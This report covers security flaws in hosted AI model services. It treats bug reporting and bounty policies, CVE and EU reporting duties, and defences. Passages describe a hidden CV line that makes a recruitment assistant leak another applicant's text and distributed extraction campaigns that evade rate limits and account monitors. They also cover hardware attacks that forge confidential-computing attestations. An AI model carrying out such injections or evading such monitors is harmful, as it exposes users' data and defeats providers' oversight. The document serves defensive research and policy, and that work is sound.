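Suppose a researcher sets up a test version of the recruitment firm's assistant and finds that a hidden line in one CV can make it reveal text from another. The researcher's report could include the test setup and the finding.

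| Detail | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact model name, called directly and not through a gateway | A general name may later refer to a different model |
| Dates | 3 November 2026, 09:10 to 10:40 UTC, with request identifiers | Staff can find the requests in their logs |
| Settings | Temperature 1, file search on, no stored memories | Staff can recreate the conditions |
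| Attempts and successes | 12 successes in 40 attempts | Staff know roughly how many attempts they need |
| Controls | 0 successes in 40 attempts without the hidden line | Staff can tell that the line caused the leak |
| Affected party | Another applicant, represented by the researcher's second account | Staff can judge who is at risk |
| Data handling | Invented CVs only | Staff know that no real applicant's data leaked during the test |

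Twelve successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 18% to 45%. Even at 18%, the provider's staff would have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once in 16 attempts. If the assistant leaked the text 30% of the time without the hidden line, the chance of the control's result, no leaks in 40 attempts, would be less than one in a million.

Sometimes a researcher can't show the full effect of a flaw with test accounts alone. rootxharsh and colleagues used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, so that they could prove they had access without having to read the code. According to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the change was to a documentation file and OpenAI did not accept it. This exposed less than downloading the code would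 have, but the researchers were still using someone else's account, hours after sending their first report. They could have asked OpenAI for permission first.

A researcher who unexpectedly receives a stranger's data should stop testing, keep only what the provider needs to identify the leak, and say in the report what they saw. If the data includes a password, trying it would be another intrusion.

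### What 264 companies' policies promise

Piao and colleagues took their sample from lists of AI products published by the research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the web for reporting rules. They found 168 policies, some little more than an e-mail address, and sorted the contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection.

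Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided these policies into 422 short passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

About 40% of the 264 companies paid for reports, and 16% accepted them under published rules without paying. Policies that mentioned AI were generally more complete. Of these, 65% gave a response time, compared with 31% of the others, though some were as vague as "as soon as possible". They were also more likely to include a safe harbour, a promise of some protection from legal action for researchers who follow the rules (67% compared with 18%).

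The policies accepted some kinds of flaw far more often than others.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, and five because the results weren't reproducible.

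Of the 33 programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid on the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The counts in the table are small, so a few policy changes could alter the percentages considerably. A written policy doesn't always reflect what a company does. The policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI flaws, but its developer had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study covers changes only up to August 2025. It lists OpenAI among the companies that accepted AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has paid for some of these reports since opening its safety programme in March 2026.

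Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. This comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the incidents come largely from news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a security flaw that a company fixes quietly.

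### Two disputed payouts

A company with a detailed policy can still disagree with researchers about what a report is worth. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article from September 2026, describes two such cases. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

In the Hacktron case, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI said the award covered only the mistake in its own sign-in system, because its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse forum.

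The article says OpenAI initially disregarded researchers who contacted it. This doesn't fit Hacktron's timeline very well, since OpenAI fixed the flaw on the day of the report, and rootxharsh and colleagues praise the quick response. Their dispute with OpenAI seems to have been about their methods, not whether the flaw was real. The payment looks low for a flaw that gave access to employees' accounts and private code, but paying for attacks on a supplier's server may encourage more of them.

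In the second case, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug in September. On a device that an attacker had already compromised, the bug exposed all of a user's ChatGPT conversations and let the attacker interact invisibly with the user's browser sessions. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See said the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for the bug's severity. The need for a compromised device may partly explain the amount, but DT Next does not give OpenAI's reasoning. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised.

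OpenAI has since raised its maximum reward, which is for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A higher maximum won't resolve disputes like these unless researchers can also tell how OpenAI rates a finding and which systems they may test.

### Proposals for reporting and legal protection

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers, and shared coordination so that a report can reach every affected company.

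A standard form would help researchers include the details that providers need to repeat a test. It could also make reporting so easy that companies receive even more weak reports. Stanley already describes a "seemingly unending deluge" from researchers who use language models. Requiring the number of attempts and a control might discourage some weak reports, though a model could invent both. The large bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added categories for language-model flaws to their forms, but Piao and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that a particular company will accept a report.

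Legal protection would reassure researchers who fear that a company will sue them for testing its systems. But a broad promise of protection could also cover someone who reads customers' data out of curiosity. A company can reduce that risk by limiting the promise to researchers who use their own accounts where possible and stop when they reach private data. Protecting a researcher whose test involves several companies is harder. Mint reports that Hacktron was taking part in OpenAI's programme under a safe-harbour arrangement, but OpenAI could hardly authorise an attack on a server that Discourse hosted.

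Shared coordination would be most useful when one technique works against several providers. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding against various commercial language systems. Most of the providers had not fixed the problem when the team behind that attack published its findings. A central coordinator could contact all the providers and agree on one publication date. But each person who receives a report before the repair could leak it, and companies may not want competitors to learn about their weaknesses.

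The policy study can't show whether the proposals have had much effect. Its data end only months after the proposals came out, and the companies with safe harbours may have adopted them before the proposals came out.

### When a hosted flaw receives a CVE

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE identifiers, and the authority for a product is often the company that makes it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, do not let an authority refuse to assign an identifier solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system.

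The authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the details to become public. It should also make the flaw public if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. These are recommendations, so a provider that quietly fixes its own service can often avoid creating a record.

A researcher who publishes a flaw has more influence over whether it gets an identifier. If the responsible authority then declines to assign one or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier. A researcher who has agreed to keep the flaw secret in return for a bounty can't use this route.

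Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method is not normally a vulnerability. A prompt that slips past an injection filter would therefore probably not qualify, but the resulting theft of a user's files might. Products that contain the same faulty code share one CVE identifier, while products with similar mistakes in separate code should each have their own. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google independently wrote their systems for handling reasoning blocks, a replay flaw in all three would need three identifiers.

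A CVE record for a hosted service can give the affected dates instead of version numbers. Google Cloud assigns CVE identifiers to critical flaws even when customers don't have to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It tags these records "exclusively-hosted-service".

### What incident databases record

Incident databases record events and the harm they caused, whereas a CVE record describes a flaw in a product. Journalists, users and researchers can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and editors review each submission.

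The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Its entry on the reasoning-block flaw, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, has an AI-written summary and an AI-written explanation of why the monitor classified the flaw as an incident. According to the explanation, harm had already occurred, which is debatable because the researchers themselves decoded the secrets. The summary also contains the phrase "thousands of private artifacts", but Panfilov and colleagues counted 912 different sensitive items, some of them from test data. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, so it is better to check an entry against the original paper before citing it.

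### Which reports the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
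- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

Manufacturers submit these reports through a single European platform. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the products. The Act's full technical requirements apply only from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

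Many model APIs probably fall outside these rules. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act covers software supplied for users to operate themselves, together with its "remote data processing solutions". Software that runs only on the provider's servers is usually out of scope. An exploited flaw in a commercial gateway program that companies install could therefore require a report, while the same flaw in a purely hosted gateway might not. A coding assistant that runs on a developer's computer but calls a hosted model is a less clear case, because the remote part may count as part of the product.

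A leak of personal data can create a separate duty to report it, whether or not the software is hosted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation responsible for the data to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A model provider that processes CVs on the recruitment firm's behalf must inform the firm without undue delay, and the firm then has to notify the authority.

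The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One leaked prompt would not necessarily qualify, but a large leak of personal data might, and the provider could then have to report the same event under both laws.

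## Which defences work across these flaws, and what do they cost?

No defence covers every flaw in a model service. Some remove a flaw by enforcing a rule in ordinary software, such as rejecting a reasoning block from the wrong account. Others leave the flaw in place but make it slower or more expensive to exploit. Almost all defences have some drawback for legitimate users.

| Kind of defence | Effect on the flaw | What legitimate users lose |
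|---|---|---|
| Returning less information | Usually raises the attacker's cost | Log-probabilities, logit bias or some accuracy |
| Isolating tenants | Removes leaks through whatever the tenants no longer share | Speed and cheaper cached tokens |
| Binding data to its context | Removes replay outside that context | Freedom to edit, branch or move conversations |
| Limiting what outputs can trigger | Removes theft through the closed channels, but not altered answers | Tasks in which untrusted text has to decide the next step |
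| Limiting and monitoring accounts | Raises the attacker's cost | Capacity, some privacy, and good service after a false alarm |
| Confidential computing | Removes the operator's routine access to the text, but not attacks on the hardware | Usually some speed |

### Closing a route or raising its price

Restricting log-probabilities made weight extraction far more expensive but didn't end it. *Caliber* (2026) proposes a milder restriction, which adds noise to the scores the API returns to accounts that the provider suspects but doesn't want to block. Because noise that barely affects one model may badly degrade another, the method scales it to the typical gap between each model's two highest logits. An attacker can repeat a query and average out independent noise, but halving the remaining error takes four times as many queries. Customers suspected by mistake also get less accurate scores.

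Separate caches stop tenants from detecting each other's cached text, but the tenants may still share a processor. *PAGE404* (2026) describes attacks on NVIDIA's GH200, a chip that can divide its graphics processor into partitions for different tenants. A spy in one partition could identify the type of work in another with roughly 90% accuracy, and could estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. Giving a customer a whole machine would avoid this leak, but the customer would pay for the machine's idle time.

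Ordinary program code can bind a block to its account and close off an application's outward channels, so neither defence depends on a model's judgement. A filter that is a model offers no such guarantee, but it can make attacks much harder. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 3,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak against a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters on prompts and answers. A later version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals a day on a service with a million daily requests.

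### What a survey of 50 defences found

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for security research on hosted models up to June 2026. They found 2,316 records, 1,487 after removing duplicates. They read 268 papers in full, kept 91, and added 29 through citations and targeted searches. Of the 120 studies, 52 present attacks, 18 present measurements or benchmarks, and 50 present defences.

The first author coded every study by features such as the security goal, the attacker and the part of the service involved. The second author independently coded 30 of the studies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 on whether a study tested adaptive attacks to 0.94 on the type of study.

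Fifty-three studies (44.2%) examined model behaviour, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only 16 (13.3%) examined service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. Service integrity means that customers get the model they paid for and a correct bill. None of the 50 defences addressed attacks that overload a service or run up its customers' bills.

Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences (30.0%). The gap may reflect limited access rather than less careful research, because outside researchers can attack a commercial API but can't install a new cache in it. In the survey's table, 12 of the 20 defences that customers can deploy had a production test, compared with only 3 of the 30 that require the provider's cooperation.

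Customers also depend on the provider for protection against the provider itself. All ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that Zhou and colleagues found for this require the provider to run a protocol or switch on the hardware, so customers can't adopt any of them alone. Cryptographic methods that keep the prompt secret from the provider are also very slow. One took about five minutes per token on a model with seven billion parameters, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

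Customers could deploy six of the survey's defences against a provider on their own. Five disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt before sending it, which protects names better than the general meaning. The sixth compares an API's answers with those from a model's published weights. In mid-2024, 11 of 31 services offering Llama models failed this test because their answers had a different distribution from those of Meta's original weights. The test can't show whether a bill is correct, and for a closed model it can only compare new answers with older ones from the same API.

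The survey's percentages describe only the studies it collected. The researchers included only representative studies of model behaviour but tried to find every study of the neglected topics, so the real imbalance is probably larger. They also missed recent work, since the collection has 55 studies from 2024 but only 28 from 2025. The number of papers on a flaw is also a poor guide to how much harm it does.

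### Why rate limits fail against many accounts

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. If an extraction needs *Q* queries and the attacker has *A* accounts, each limited to *L* queries a day, it takes:

days = *Q* / (*A* × *L*)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the extraction needs 10 million queries and the limit is 1,000 a day.

- One account: 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000 days, or about 27 years
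- 1,000 accounts: 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 1,000) = 10 days

The provider would have to limit each account to one query a day for the extraction to take 1,000 accounts 27 years, and that limit would make the service useless to everyone else. With the 20,000 accounts in the proxy network that Anthropic described, this hypothetical extraction would take half a day.

Some real campaigns stay far below any practical limit. Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or only about six requests per account per day. Limits also do little against small attacks. Inferring a password from the length of a model's reasoning took 1,600 requests, which one account could send in less than two days.

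A rate limit is more useful if accounts are hard to obtain. If each account cost an attacker an illustrative $50 in false documents and payment cards, 1,000 accounts would cost $50,000. But stricter identity checks also delay genuine students and small companies.

### What account monitoring catches

Older detectors look for unusual queries within each account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two of them, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an attacker's account contains all of the extraction queries and an honest account contains none. Neither assumption holds if the attacker spreads these queries over thousands of accounts or mixes them with other customers' requests. Newer detectors therefore examine the traffic of many accounts together.

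Khilar tested this approach by adding 50 simulated attacker accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user, to a week of real ChatGPT conversations. The monitor then searched for groups of accounts whose prompts shifted towards the same topics. Khilar developed the monitor on one set of weeks, fixed its settings, and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

Three versions of the monitor detected campaigns based on a mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged each account separately caught almost no campaigns. When half the attackers' prompts were ordinary, two versions of the monitor detected no campaigns, while the third detected them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up.

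The best-hidden campaigns escaped detection by all three versions, but their data was less useful to the attacker. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and gave it a mathematics test. Data from the campaigns that escaped improved the model's score by at most 42% as much as data from a detectable campaign. Monitoring may therefore make extraction less useful even when it doesn't catch anyone, though this result comes from one small model and one test.

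The monitor would probably perform much worse on a large commercial service. In the main tests, the attackers' accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Fifty attacker accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. If the provider divided the 100,000 accounts into groups of 250, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about eight false alarms a week, and few of the attackers' accounts would fall into the same group.

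The monitor also can't distinguish extraction from legitimate work that looks similar. When ten simulated accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might, they set off the alarm about as often as the simulated extraction did. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to investigate, not a reason to ban accounts automatically.

A provider could investigate a suspected group by slowing its access at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams that had backup accounts. The test took twelve weeks and would slow down any innocent customers in the group.

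Monitoring is more useful when the provider has other evidence. Khilar found that a provider that had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, and knew the campaign's size, could use the similarity of their prompts to find 96% to 100% of the campaign. Anthropic reports that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, and signs like these could identify the first accounts. This monitoring requires the provider to analyse honest customers' prompts too, which may conflict with promises not to retain those prompts.

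### Confidential computing and its speed

Confidential computing is meant to stop a machine's operator from reading the memory of a program running on it. The processor encrypts the memory with keys that the operator doesn't have. Recent graphics processors extend this protection to a model's weights, prompts and answers. The hardware also signs a statement of which software it loaded, called an attestation, which the customer can check before sending a prompt. The customer still has to know what that software does, because a program that logs every prompt can have a valid attestation.

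Measurements of how much confidential mode slows processing differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processor handled 4% to 8% less work in this mode, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on the same type of processor, with the first token taking 21.8% longer to arrive on a smaller model and 27.8% longer on a larger one.

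Wang and colleagues also report that throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, dropped by 17.7% and 21.1%. They calculated these percentages by dividing the difference by the lower throughput of the confidential setup. As a share of normal throughput, the losses were about 15.0% and 17.5%.

Software settings may explain part of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 when they configured the software well, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Each instruction from the main processor to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A test program that sent about 181 separate instructions per step took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection, but 1.04 times as long when it sent the same work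 as one prepared group.

Training slowed more, by 10% to 13% on eight processors, because the processors had to exchange large amounts of encrypted data. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure. They measured speed and assumed that the security worked.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

A malicious operator may have physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that records data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The data is encrypted, but identical data produces identical ciphertext, which let them recover a key that Intel processors use for attestation.

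With that key, the researchers could forge attestations for software running without protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer could therefore receive proof of protection that appeared valid while the operator read every prompt.

Intel and AMD don't promise protection against such physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption on its current processors. Some services now verify that a machine is in a secure data centre or accept only particular processors. These checks help, but the customer must trust whoever controls the building.

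Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation key. Side channels may also remain, because encrypting the memory doesn't stop a cached prompt from producing a faster reply. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says researchers have not systematically studied leaks from prompt caches and speculative decoding inside protected hardware.

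Confidential computing is therefore probably most useful when an AI company rents machines in a data centre that a separate, trusted company controls. The AI company's staff can't attach a device to the memory, and the encryption makes it much harder for them to read prompts through software. Confidential computing offers much less protection against an unknown reseller who runs a server at home.

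### How to verify a fix

A provider that has repaired a flaw should repeat the original attack both on the repaired system and on a test copy with the repair switched off. If the attack fails on the test copy too, the test may be broken, and the attack's failure on the repaired system is little evidence that the repair works.

The next step is to vary the attack, because a repair may block only the reported version. Of the 20 defences of model behaviour in Zhou and colleagues' survey, only five had been fully tested against attackers who adapt, while seven had been partially tested and eight not at all. The survey recommends telling testers exactly how the defence works and reporting how many queries and how much computing power they used. A defence that relies on a secret design may fail once somebody discovers it.

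Providers also need to test related models. Panfilov and colleagues took six models from each of three providers and checked whether reasoning blocks from each model worked with all six, a total of 36 combinations per provider. A repair that stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from decoding a block from Opus 4.8 would not be enough if Sonnet 4.5 could still decode it. The provider should repeat the tests between accounts, between conversations, and on any cloud platform that hosts its models.

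The provider and its customers should keep the test and rerun it after changes to the model, the server software or the gateway. Customers may not know when a hosted service changes, so they need to run the test on a schedule. It should include legitimate uses that the repair might break, such as resuming an old session or deleting part of a conversation.

They should also check whether the repair has created a new leak. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that output filters can do this. For example, if a filter blocks only answers that match protected text, an attacker can have the model repeat a guess and, if the answer is blocked, learn that the guess was right.
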